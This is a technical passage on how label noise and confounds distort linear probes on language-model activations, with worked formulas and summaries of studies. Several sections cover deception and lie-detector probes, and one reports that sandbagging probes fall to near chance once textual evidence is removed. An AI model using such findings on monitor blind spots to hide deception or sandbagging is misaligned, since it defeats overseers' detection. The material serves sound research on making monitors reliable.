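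Van Rooyen and colleagues trained classifiers on 800 such examples in each of 125 trials and averaged the error rates. Classifiers trained with the hinge loss had an error rate of 15% when 10% of the labels were flipped and 42% when 40% were flipped. Those trained with the unhinged loss made no errors in either case.

This example overstates the danger for probes. It requires a classifier without a constant term, but probes normally have one, and van Rooyen and colleagues note that the example has a trivial solution once a constant is added. It also depends on an unusual arrangement of points. If both classes are normal with the same covariance, unpenalised logistic regression still finds the LDA direction when labels are flipped at random. The symmetry argument that Marks and Tegmark used for correct labels still applies, because after whitening, the points sharing a noisy label are a mixture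 of the two true classes, and that mixture is symmetric about the line through the classes' means.

A Taylor expansion shows where logistic regression can go wrong. For small scores, the logistic loss is approximately

log 2 − ys/2 + s²/8.

Flipping a label changes only the sign of the middle term, so random flips multiply that term by 1 − 2ρ on average, as in least squares. Any change in direction must come from examples with large scores, where the approximation fails. A strong ℓ2 penalty keeps all the scores small, and van Rooyen and colleagues prove that it turns the direction towards the difference of means for many losses besides the logistic loss.

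The difference of means can be robust to flipped labels and still be a poor classifier. On one of the paper's real datasets, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% both with correct labels and with 20% of them flipped. The hinge loss had an error rate of 5% with correct labels, 15% with 10% flipped and 21% with 20% flipped, so the difference of means became the better choice somewhere between 10% and 20%.

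### The cost in labelled examples

With a finite sample, label flips shrink the signal in the estimated δ but leave the noise about the same size. The formulas and figures below come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. They assume balanced classes and a known Σ, as when a developer has plenty of unlabelled activations.

With n examples, the estimated difference of means is (1 − 2ρ)δ plus sampling noise with covariance 4Σ/n. (Flips also add a little noise along δ itself, but this changes only the length of the estimate.) A probe's length doesn't affect its SNR, so we can divide by 1 − 2ρ. That leaves δ plus noise e with covariance

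4Σ / (n(1 − 2ρ)²).

This is the noise one would get from n(1 − 2ρ)² correct labels. For example, 2,000 labels are equivalent to 1,280 correct ones when 10% are flipped, 320 when 30% are flipped, and 80 when 40% are flipped.

The difference-of-means probe has weights δ + e. On average, the gap between the class means of its score is ‖δ‖², and the variance of the score within a class is δᵀΣδ plus the average of eᵀΣe. This gives approximately

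SNR² = ‖δ‖⁴ / (δᵀΣδ + 4tr(Σ²)/(n(1 − 2ρ)²)),

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ. For LDA, replacing n by n(1 − 2ρ)² in the earlier formula for a known Σ gives

SNR² = S⁴ / (S² + 4d/(n(1 − 2ρ)²)).

The factor (1 − 2ρ)² is the same for the difference of means and LDA, but it multiplies different amounts of noise. With the difference of means, a direction with a hundredth of another's variance contributes a ten-thousandth as much noise, while with LDA all d directions contribute equally.

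Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and there are 2,000 labelled examples. In 50 directions the within-class variance is 1, and the part of δ in these directions has squared length 9. In the other 4,046 directions the variance is 0.01, and the part of δ there has squared length only 0.07. S² is then 9/1 + 0.07/0.01 = 16, so the low-variance directions contribute 7 of the 16 even though they contain little of δ's squared length. A perfect probe would have an SNR of 4.

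The table gives the SNR of four probes: the difference of means, LDA, LDA with 0.1 added to every eigenvalue of Σ, and LDA restricted to the 50 high-variance directions.

| Labels flipped | Difference of means | LDA | LDA, 0.1 added | LDA, top 50 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.01 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 2.98 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| 20% | 2.98 | 2.57 | 3.14 | 2.95 |
| 30% | 2.92 | 1.95 | 3.04 | 2.90 |
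| 40% | 2.67 | 1.08 | 2.63 | 2.65 |

With correct labels, LDA is the best of the four. It falls behind the difference of means once about 9.5% of the labels are wrong. At 30%, AUROC has dropped from 0.989 to 0.916 for LDA, but only from 0.983 to 0.981 for the difference of means, even though neither probe's expected direction has changed.

More labeled examples would reverse the order again, because the difference of means can't exceed an SNR of 3.02 here, however large the sample. LDA overtakes it at about 1,300 examples when the labels are correct and at about 8,200 when 30% of them are flipped.

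Adding 0.1 to the eigenvalues avoids most of the damage and keeps some of the benefit of the low-variance directions. The best amount to add rises with the flip rate, from about 0.01 with correct labels (an SNR of 3.48) to 0.07 with 30% flipped (3.04) and 0.3 with 40% flipped (2.70). An amount tuned on correct labels is therefore too small for noisy ones. At each of these flip rates, the tuned probe does better than all four in the table, although at 30% the gain over adding 0.1 is tiny.

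The numbers depend on how δ is spread over the directions. If the low-variance directions contained none of δ, LDA would have no advantage even with perfect labels. If they contained much more of it, LDA could also have an advantage with 30% of the labels flipped.

Random flips do much more damage when positives are rare. The effective number of labels, meaning the number of correct labels that would be equally useful, is n times the squared correlation between the true and observed labels. In the 9-to-1 example with 30% flipped, only 21% of the examples labelled positive are really positive, and the effective number is just 6% of n, compared with 16% for balanced classes. If only 1% of the examples are positive, even a 5% flip rate reduces the effective number to 14% of n. A developer building a monitor for rare behaviour should therefore check the examples labelled positive first, since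 there are few of them and most may be wrong.

The same formula helps decide how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose raters err independently 30% of the time and there is money for 6,000 judgements. One judgement on each of 6,000 examples is as useful as 960 correct labels. Three judgements on each of 2,000 examples, decided by majority vote, reduce the error rate to 21.6% but are only as useful as 645 correct labels. As long as new examples are easy to get, labelling more of them is better than labelling the same ones repeatedly. The calculation assumes balanced classes. Voting helps even less if raters tend to make the same mistakes on difficult examples, but the errors are then no longer random.

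### Low-variance directions in image networks

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found much the same pattern in image networks as the table shows. They froze the weights of three networks pretrained on ImageNet and fitted logistic regression probes to 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with a random wrong class but kept the test labels correct.

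They then computed the principal components of the features without using the labels, and fitted the probe to only the first k. Fitting it to all the components is equivalent to using the original features, because rotation doesn't change the penalty. Any difference therefore comes from dropping low-variance directions.

With correct labels, keeping all or nearly all of the components worked best. With 40% of the labels wrong, it was best to keep about 40 to 60 of the 512 or 1,280 components. For EfficientNet-B0, which has the largest of the three feature spaces, accuracy fell from 88.8% with correct labels to 49.0% with 40% wrong. Keeping about 60 components raised it to 85.0%, a gain of 36.0 points. The gains for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 were 12.7 and 12.8 points.

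Dropping directions helps if they contain little information about the classes. Wang and Zhang measured how the squared distances of the class means from the overall mean divide among the components. The first 40 components held at least 98.5% of the total in all three networks, although the first 60 held only 59% to 73% of the variance. But this measure is closer to ‖δ‖² than to S². In the 4,096-dimensional example, the top 50 directions hold 99% of ‖δ‖² but only 56% of S², so the directions outside Wang and Zhang's first 40 components may still be useful to a probe.

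Part of the benefit comes from having fewer dimensions. Projecting the features onto the same number of random directions gave roughly 40% to 75% of the gain. The rest of the gain is evidence that the choice of directions also matters.

The practical conclusion changes when the comparison uses a properly tuned penalty. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 of the images, with correct labels, to choose the number of components, the strength of the ℓ2 penalty, or both. The table gives the test accuracy when 40% of the other 4,000 labels are wrong.

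| Network | All directions, default penalty | Chosen components, default penalty | Chosen components, tuned penalty | All directions, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 58.2% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The probe with all directions and a tuned penalty did best in every row, and in every row at 20% noise too. So most of the 36-point gain makes up for a badly chosen penalty. Wang and Zhang therefore recommend tuning the penalty, and present the experiment with components as a way to diagnose where a probe overfits. In the calculated example too, dropping the low-variance directions helps LDA when 30% of the labels are flipped, but keeping them with a suitable penalty works better.

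The flip rates don't translate directly to two-class probes. With ten balanced classes, flipping 40% of the labels multiplies the distances between class means by 1 − 0.4 × 10/9, or 0.56. Flipping 22% of the labels would have the same effect in a two-class problem. A 40% flip rate is therefore much less damaging with ten classes than it would be with two.

The effect was also weaker on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. There, keeping every direction was still best at 20% noise, and dropping some gained only 1.7 points at 40% and 4.3 points at 60%. The experiments used only convolutional image classifiers, not language models. Wang and Zhang also didn't whiten the features. Whitening followed by the same weak penalty would make the low-variance directions easier to use, so it would probably do more harm under label noise, but they didn't test this.

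Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) made a similar theoretical connection between small variances and overfitting earlier, in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*. They studied features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image. Under their assumptions, the feature matrix has a few large singular values, in directions that align with the true classes, and the rest are small. They bound the error of a penalised least-squares probe under normally distributed label noise. In that bound, the noise from the small singular values is divided by the penalty strength, so a stronger penalty reduces it. The bound applies to error on the training examples, measured against their true labels, so it doesn't directly cover new examples.

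A probe can fit noisy labels perfectly and still be useful. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes a setting in which a weak model labels the data for a stronger one, which may be a linear probe on activations. The weak model's labels can look almost like random guesses, and the strong model can reproduce them exactly, yet it still classifies new examples correctly if there are enough labels. The result is asymptotic, though, and a weak model's errors needn't be random in the sense used here.

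### Tests on language models

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) directly tested the shrinking of δ in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They computed steering vectors as differences of means for six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Each training set had 800 pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without. They swapped the two labels in up to 40% of the pairs and compared the resulting vectors with those from correct labels.

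As the algebra predicts, the vector became much shorter but its direction barely changed. Steering got significantly worse for most behaviours once more than 20% of the pairs had swapped labels, because Anderson and colleagues had set the steering strength for the original vector and did not change it. They conclude that retuning the length could make steering almost unaffected by this kind of error. If the flip rate ρ is known, dividing the vector by 1 − 2ρ should restore its length. At a flip rate of 30%, this means multiplying it by 2.5.

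They also tried a robust estimate of each class mean that gives less weight to activations far from the centre. With this estimate, steering worked nearly as well as with correct labels, except when 40% of the pairs had swapped labels. The improvement came from the vector's length, since its angle was about the same as with the ordinary mean. A probe that only ranks examples would therefore gain little from the robust estimate.

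There is less evidence for fitted probes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses logistic regression probes to evaluate sparse autoencoders. When it flipped 5%, 10% and 15% of the probes' labels, the correlation on which the evaluation relies fell slightly. This is only weak evidence of how well the probes themselves classified new text.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 113 two-class datasets and activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels and measured AUROC against correct labels. One probe was logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty on the raw activations. The other used 128 features of a sparse autoencoder, chosen by how much their averages differed between the labelled classes. On average, the second probe was no better than the first at any flip rate, although having far fewer weights to fit could have helped it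 resist noise.

The result isn't evidence against reducing the number of directions in general, because choosing autoencoder features differs from keeping high-variance directions, and the penalty on the raw probe already limits how far it can fit wrong labels. Neither this study nor the one by Anderson and colleagues compares the difference of means with LDA or a whitened probe under the same flips, so the crossover in the calculated example is still a prediction for language models. It would be easy to test by flipping labels in a reliably labeled dataset.

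In most of their other comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method by its AUROC on validation data. They didn't do this for flipped labels, because they considered the choice arbitrary when the validation labels are wrong too. For random flips, this is too pessimistic. Cannings and colleagues recall a known result that, for any classifier, the error rate measured on flipped labels is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) times the true error rate. The better of two classifiers therefore still has the lower expected error. For balanced classes the AUROC behaves in the same way, and a true value A becomes

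½ + (1 − 2ρ)(A − ½).

The probes keep the same order on average, but the gaps between them shrink. With 30% of the labels flipped, true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93 become 0.680 and 0.672. With a few hundred validation examples, a gap of 0.008 is well within sampling error, so choosing a penalty this way requires either many more noisy labels or a small set of correct ones.

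## Labels that are wrong in a systematic way

Human and language-model annotators rarely make mistakes at random. They misjudge hard cases, trust confident wording or share a misconception. Randomly flipped labels leave the difference-of-means and LDA directions unchanged, as do some systematic errors. Other systematic errors rotate both directions, by amounts that depend on the variance of the feature that misled the annotators.

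### Errors on hard cases

Suppose both classes are normal with the same covariance Σ and means μ₀ and μ₀ + δ. Let s = w·x be the LDA score of an activation x, with w = Σ⁻¹δ. Suppose also that annotators make more mistakes near the boundary, and that the chance of an error depends on x only through s, though it may also depend on the true class.

Within a class, the covariance between x and s is Σw = δ, and the variance of s is wᵀΣw = S², the square of the best possible SNR. For a normal distribution, the average activation of negative examples with score s is therefore

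μ₀ + δ(s − w·μ₀)/S².

For positive examples, μ₀ + δ takes the place of μ₀. This adds δ at the front and subtracts w·δ = S² inside the bracket, which removes δ again. The average is thus the same in both classes, and it moves only along δ as the score changes. The mean of the examples with a given label is an average of such points, so the labelled means differ by

δ(s̄₁ − s̄₀)/S²,

where s̄₁ and s̄₀ are the average scores of the examples labelled positive and negative. The difference of means keeps its direction as long as s̄₁ is larger. The scatter of activations around these points is the same at every score and in both classes, so the errors change the within-class covariance only by a multiple of δδᵀ. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, LDA then keeps its direction too.

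In the earlier example with δ = (3, 1) and variances 9 and 1, an annotator who labels an example positive whenever its LDA score is above the midpoint gets 24% of the labels wrong. The labelled means nevertheless differ by (4.2, 1.4), which is 1.4δ, and both probes point in the right direction. But their measured performance is misleading. LDA has an AUROC of 1 on new labels from the same annotator, but still only 0.84 on the true labels.

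If the activations aren't normal, their average at a given score may curve away from δ, and labelling errors on hard cases can then change the probe's direction. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows, without assuming normality, that minimising the error rate on the noisy labels also leads to the best classifier for the true ones. This holds if the chance of a wrong label depends on the activation but not on the true class, and stays below one half. The guarantee doesn't cover the difference of means or LDA, because neither minimises the error rate.

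### Errors that follow another feature

Now suppose half of a set of statements are true and half have confident wording, with no relation between the two. Annotators accept 20% of the confident falsehoods, reject 20% of the hesitant truths, and get everything else right. Overall, 10% of the labels are wrong. Of the statements labelled true, 90% are true and 60% are confident. Of those labelled false, 10% are true and 40% are confident. If confident wording moves activations by φ, the labelled means differ by

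0.8δ + 0.2φ.

The φ term arises because the errors favour one label for confident statements and the other for hesitant ones. If long statements were harder to judge but errors were equally common in both directions, length would have the same average in both labelled classes and would add nothing to the difference.

That protection disappears when one class is rare. Suppose 10% of texts are positive, half of each class is long, and annotators mislabel 5% of short texts and 25% of long ones, with the same error rates for positives and negatives. They label 14% of short texts and 30% of long texts positive. Long texts then make up 68% of the labelled positives but 45% of the labelled negatives, so the probe learns length as well.

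The effect of the extra term depends on the probe. Suppose the first coordinate is the truth axis, with a gap of 1.6 between the labelled means and a variance of 1 within the labelled classes, and the second is the confound, the feature that the errors follow. Suppose also that the two coordinates are uncorrelated within the labelled classes. The difference of means weights each coordinate by its gap, and LDA weights it by the gap divided by its within-class variance.

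| Confound | Probe | Weights | Angle to truth axis | Confound's share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet: gap 0.1, variance 0.04 | Difference of means | (1.6, 0.1) | 4° | under 0.1% |
| | LDA | (1.6, 2.5) | 57° | 9% |
| Loud: gap 2, variance 25 | Difference of means | (1.6, 2) | 51° | 98% |
| | LDA | (1.6, 0.08) | 3° | 6% |

The two confounds are about equally strong relative to their own spread, with gaps of 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. Whitening amplifies the low-variance confound and suppresses the high-variance one, so neither the whitened nor the unwhitened probe is safer in general.

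The angles overstate the immediate harm from the quiet confound. On data like the training set, it accounts for only 9% of the variance of the LDA score, whereas the loud confound accounts for almost all of the variance of the difference-of-means score. The quiet confound becomes dangerous when it varies more in deployment than in the labelled set. If its variance rises from 0.04 to 1, it accounts for 71% of the variance of the LDA score, but still only 0.4% for the difference of means.

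Label errors also tend to create a correlation that the table leaves out. Among statements labelled true, the false ones were mislabelled because they are worded confidently, so truth and confidence are negatively correlated within that group. If the two coordinates are instead uncorrelated over the whole dataset, with the same gaps and variances, the LDA angles become 67 and 4.5 degrees.

Someone who doesn't know the confound can't tell from variance alone which directions to trust. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found this with deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. GPT-4o labelled their training data of role-playing scenarios, and they dropped the responses it labelled ambiguous. On a test set of reports about insider trading, a probe fitted to full activations had an AUROC of 0.706. Restricting it to about 15 principal components,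 chosen using labels from the test domain, raised this to 0.929. The same number of highest-variance components did far worse. They searched only the top 100 components of standardised activations, so the result is weak evidence about very low-variance directions.

### Why more data and held-out accuracy don't reveal the error

The difference 0.8δ + 0.2φ does not depend on n. With more statements from the same annotators, the estimate gets closer to the wrong direction, and the results of stability checks improve.

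The worse probe can score higher on held-out labels that have the same faults. In the quiet example, if scores are roughly normal, the measured AUROC is 0.882 for LDA and 0.872 for the difference of means, because the confound helps predict the faulty labels. In the loud example, the figures are 0.88 and 0.68. LDA scores higher in both examples, although it is the more contaminated probe in the quiet one. When the label errors are random flips, the measured order of two probes is correct on average.

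Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this distortion can be in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They had both people and a language model check 3,224 answers, which language models had written from reference texts, for unsupported claims. The model judge was right on 74.9% of answers. A detector that prompts a language model with three worked examples had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.929 on the judge's labels and 0.692 on the human ones, presumably because the detector and judge made many of the same mistakes. When 15% of the test labels were flipped at random, the same detector scored 0.613, so random errors made it look worse.

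The reported effect of noisy training labels is smaller. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that systematic label noise, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection, but their results show no significant difference between the two. A fine-tuned detector's score fell from 0.663 with clean training labels to between 0.631 and 0.643 with either kind of noise. None of their detectors is a linear probe.

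*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) labelled Qwen-3-8B's answers by word overlap, by an alignment score and by a language-model judge. Probes had the highest AUROC with the judge's labels, and the paper recommends such labels. The judge's labels may well be more accurate, but the high AUROC could also mean that the judge's mistakes are easy to predict from the activations.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that disagreements between weak sources of labels, such as several annotators, contain no information about an error that all of them share. The result applies to linear models trained with squared loss on labels from these sources, including a penalised least-squares probe on frozen activations. The paper also constructs two situations with the same inputs and the same weak labels but different truths. The first source should get 5/8 of the weight in one situation and 3/8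 in the other, but no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations.

Li and Cai's theory also explains why the size of the label error is a poor guide to the trained model's error. A linear probe can inherit only those errors that a linear function of the activations can predict. In one of their examples, two sets of sources have the same average squared error of 5, but the trained model's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

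### Probes trained on confounded labels

A confound can do the same damage as systematically wrong labels, even when every label is correct. If all the true statements in a training set are worded confidently and all the false ones hesitantly, an annotator who judged only by confidence would assign exactly the same labels.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied such a case with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore the same, so a probe fitted to those trials could be tracking either.

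A Gemma-2-9B model, trained by reward to play the game, lied on every rival trial. At its final layer, logistic regression probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, so they ranked nearly all of them backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000, but they also had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. Since the prompt states the bit, these probes may also be detecting a copy of the input.

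Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that both classified held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in the system prompt used when fitting them.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt lie-detection probes from earlier work and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther. In a second version, both answers appeared after the character's system prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. A separate test put truth and compliance in conflict. For example, the model had to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer used round ones. The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes.

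| Training data | Answers under their own prompts | Both answers under the character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

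All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, and the remaining probe ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. In the probes' training data, the honest answers had usually also been the compliant ones.

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression. Its training data resemble those in the first row, but add one more topic and, more importantly, questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. On these questions the false answer complies with the prompt, and the model also gives it more than 99% of the probability. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect score on compliance is no surprise, because they designed the data for it. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. Their three confound tests probably don't cover every confound, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed them all but scored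 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Sometimes the confound is text that openly mentions the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed such text, for example system prompts or written reasoning, from tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. On models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, probes reached an AUROC of 0.51 for sandbagging, hardly better than guessing, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on the unfiltered data.

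None of these studies fitted a difference of means and an LDA probe to the same confounded labels. The closest is Holstege and colleagues' comparison of raw and whitened logistic regression, which clearly favoured whitening only on images. The loud and quiet cases therefore come from algebra, and nobody has measured which is more common in language models.

### Finding and reducing the error

An easy first check is to test how well the suspected feature predicts the labels by itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its difference-of-means probes with simple classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a rule based on length in all 20 runs. Some of the stored labels were also wrong, but correcting them changed no reported figure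 by more than 0.018, so wrong labels don't explain the result.

Once a feature is suspected of influencing the labels, balancing the data on that feature removes its contribution to the difference in means without correcting any labels. Among the confident statements in the earlier example, all those labelled false are false, and 83% of those labelled true are true. Both groups are worded confidently, so their means differ by 0.83δ. The difference for the hesitant statements is also 0.83δ, so the average of the two differences has no φ term. For LDA, the covariance should also be computed from the balanced data.

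A *contrast pair* contains the same text with two opposite answers, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels shared features such as topic, length and style without anyone having to identify them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used contrast pairs on models fine-tuned to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, such as accepting sums whose first digit was too high by one. The probes were trained on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, where the labels were correct, and tested on whether they could recover the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap in AUROC between the mistaken and the correct answers without contrast pairs, and 75% with them.

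Training on paired answers doesn't cancel a feature that changes together with the answer. The third probe in the lie-detector table, which was trained on paired replies to the same prompt, performed well when both answers shared a system prompt but had the worst compliance score of the four probes. Pairing also doesn't help if annotators share a misconception about which answer is right.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid annotators' errors by using no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. Across six models and ten datasets, it was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. On Bob's hard questions, however, it recovered only 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy examples, less than the supervised probes did,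 and 15% when fitted to all the examples.

The most direct remedy is a small set of carefully checked labels, especially one that includes confident falsehoods and hesitant truths. In the quiet example, changing the confound by two standard deviations shifts the LDA score by 1.0, compared with a truth gap of 2.56, but shifts the difference-of-means score by only 0.04. The LDA shifts look like noise on ordinary examples, but on confident falsehoods and hesitant truths they all go in the wrong direction.

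A few dozen checked labels are far too few to refit thousands of weights, but they can help choose between two probes or among a few penalties. Li and Cai prove a similar result for weighting m sources of labels. The number of clean labels needed depends on at most m − 1 unresolved directions, not on the dimension of the activations.

Finally, a developer can fit both the difference of means and LDA and compare their scores. The Euclidean angle between the weights is little help here, since Mehrafarin and Konstas routinely found angles of more than 70 degrees between probe weights and patterns. Within the labelled classes, the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.39 in the loud example, which is a clear warning, but 0.96 in the quiet one. On broader text, where the quiet confound has a variance of 1, the correlation in the quiet example falls to 0.59. Comparing scores requires no labels,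 so the developer can do it on deployment traffic and read the texts on which the two probes disagree most. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a confound that matches every training label can bias both probes in the same way.

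## Checking a fitted probe: accuracy, transfer, similarity and intervention

After finding the texts on which two probes disagree, we may still need an outside standard to decide which probe to trust. This could be verified labels, another dataset, a reference probe or the model's behaviour. Not all of these standards are relevant to the choice of inner product.

### Accuracy on clean held-out labels

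The simplest check is to run each probe on new examples with verified labels. If the scores are roughly normal, the probe with the higher AUROC has the higher SNR on similar data. This doesn't show whether the probe detects the concept or something correlated with it, so it helps to compare the probe with a baseline that doesn't use the activations.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared all three common probes on the same models in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave each model a system prompt with one instruction and a user message with the opposite one, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text. Each probe had to predict which instruction the model would follow in 41 such conflicts. The table gives the best balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

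| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | LDA | Prompt features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The last column shows results for a baseline classifier that is given only the conflict, the wording style of each message and which instruction was in the system prompt. The difference of means does about as well as the baseline, while LDA beats the baseline by 16 to 20 points. This is strong evidence for whitening when the aim is detection on familiar data.

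But the baseline is probably too weak, because it adds up a separate contribution for each feature and can't account for interactions between them. For example, a model that always answers in plain text follows the system prompt when the system prompt asks for plain text, and the user otherwise, so predicting which side wins requires considering the conflict and the arrangement together. A better baseline would narrow LDA's lead over surface features, but it wouldn't change the order of the three probes. LDA's best result for Qwen also comes from the last token of the response, when the model has already complied with one side, whereas the Llama results come from the last token of the prompt.

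LDA may have outperformed logistic regression because it was fitted on more data. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report using 5,000 balanced examples and five-fold cross-validation for logistic regression, which leaves 4,000 training examples per fold for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They fitted LDA with almost no regularisation, which usually works very badly when there are about as many examples as dimensions. LDA's accuracy of 0.97 therefore suggests that it had more examples, and their benchmark could have supplied about 20,000 for Llama.

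By contrast, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that accuracy usually fell when they whitened the sentence embeddings of eight models and trained linear classifiers on seven datasets. The only exception was a rise of 0.14 points. Accuracy generally fell more for embeddings with more dimensions, and the pattern is clearer when the results are compared by the number of examples per dimension.

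| Embedding and dataset | Examples per dimension | Raw accuracy | Whitened accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 13.9 | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| OpenAI, film reviews | 6.9 | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 2.6 | 87.1% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA, customer reviews | 0.9 | 90.4% | 60.8% |

Sampling error would produce this pattern. With 2.6 examples per dimension, LDA keeps about 78% of the best SNR, which would lower an accuracy of 87.1% to about 81% before counting any noise in δ. The last row has fewer examples than dimensions. Wadia and colleagues showed that whitening in this case removes the similarities a classifier relies on. Regularisation must matter too, because whitening with an invertible matrix can't change the best unpenalised logistic fit.

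Forooghi and colleagues also measured how evenly the embeddings spread over all directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaMA 2, whitening raised this score from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while average accuracy fell by 15 points. An even spread is therefore no evidence that a whitened probe will work. Their advice against whitening is sound for someone who has a few thousand labelled examples and doesn't use shrinkage, but it has little bearing on LDA with many examples per dimension.

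### Flipping more labels and refitting

A probe can do badly because of its inner product or because it had too few good labels, and held-out accuracy doesn't show which. One way to find out is to deliberately make the training labels worse. The method below follows from the earlier formulas for random label noise, not from a published experiment.

Suppose the classes are balanced, a share ρ of the training labels is already wrong at random, and one flips a further share f of each class. The effective number of labels is then n(1 − 2ρ)²(1 − 2f)². Putting this into the earlier SNR formulas gives, for both the difference of means and LDA with a known covariance,

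1/SNR² = a + b/(1 − 2f)².

The constants a and b differ between the probes. The constant a is the value 1/SNR² would have with unlimited labels, and b measures how much having few or noisy labels degrades the probe. The existing error rate ρ affects only b, so one can estimate a without knowing ρ.

1. Set aside a test set with verified labels and leave those labels alone.
2. Compute Σ_tot from unlabelled activations and keep it fixed, so that flipping changes only the estimate of δ.
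3. Flip a share f of the training labels in each class, refit both probes and measure their AUROC on the test set. Repeat this with different random flips and average.
4. Convert each AUROC to an SNR, which is √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC).
5. Do this for several values of f and fit a straight line to 1/SNR² against 1/(1 − 2f)².

In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, the difference of means has an SNR of 3.00 and LDA has 2.98. Flipping another 25% of the labels, which makes 30% wrong in total, lowers these to 2.92 and 1.95. For LDA, 1/SNR² rises from 0.113 at f = 0, where 1/(1 − 2f)² is 1, to 0.263 at f = 0.25, where it is 4. Extending the line through these points back to 1/(1 − 2f)² = 0 gives 0.063, an SNR of 4.0. The same calculation for the difference of means gives an SNR of about 3.0. So although the two probes have nearly the same SNR before the extra flips,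 only LDA would gain much from more labels.

With a penalised probe, the penalty should stay the same throughout. The method also becomes unreliable when the AUROC is very close to 1, because a tiny error in the AUROC then causes a large error in the SNR.

Randomly flipping labels can't uncover a systematic error. If the labels already give the direction 0.8δ + 0.2φ, where φ is the effect of confident wording, random flips shorten that vector without changing its direction, so a badly contaminated probe can easily pass the check. It is more useful to flip labels based on the suspected feature. For example, one can relabel more of the confident falsehoods as true, refit both probes and see which loses more accuracy on verified confident falsehoods. LDA should lose more if confident wording is a low-variance feature, and the difference of means should lose more if it is a high-variance feature.

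At the extreme, one can shuffle all the training labels. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this three times and got balanced accuracies of 0.494 to 0.498, which is good evidence that their test labels hadn't leaked into training. The result doesn't help in choosing an inner product, since any probe should score 0.5 when its training labels are random.

### Transfer to other datasets

A probe can fail on a new dataset for two reasons. The concept may move activations in a different direction there, or the other features may vary differently, which affects only probes that use a covariance to cancel that variation. To tell these apart, one can keep δ from the original data and recompute Σ_tot from unlabelled activations of the new dataset. If a whitened probe's accuracy recovers, the old covariance caused the failure.

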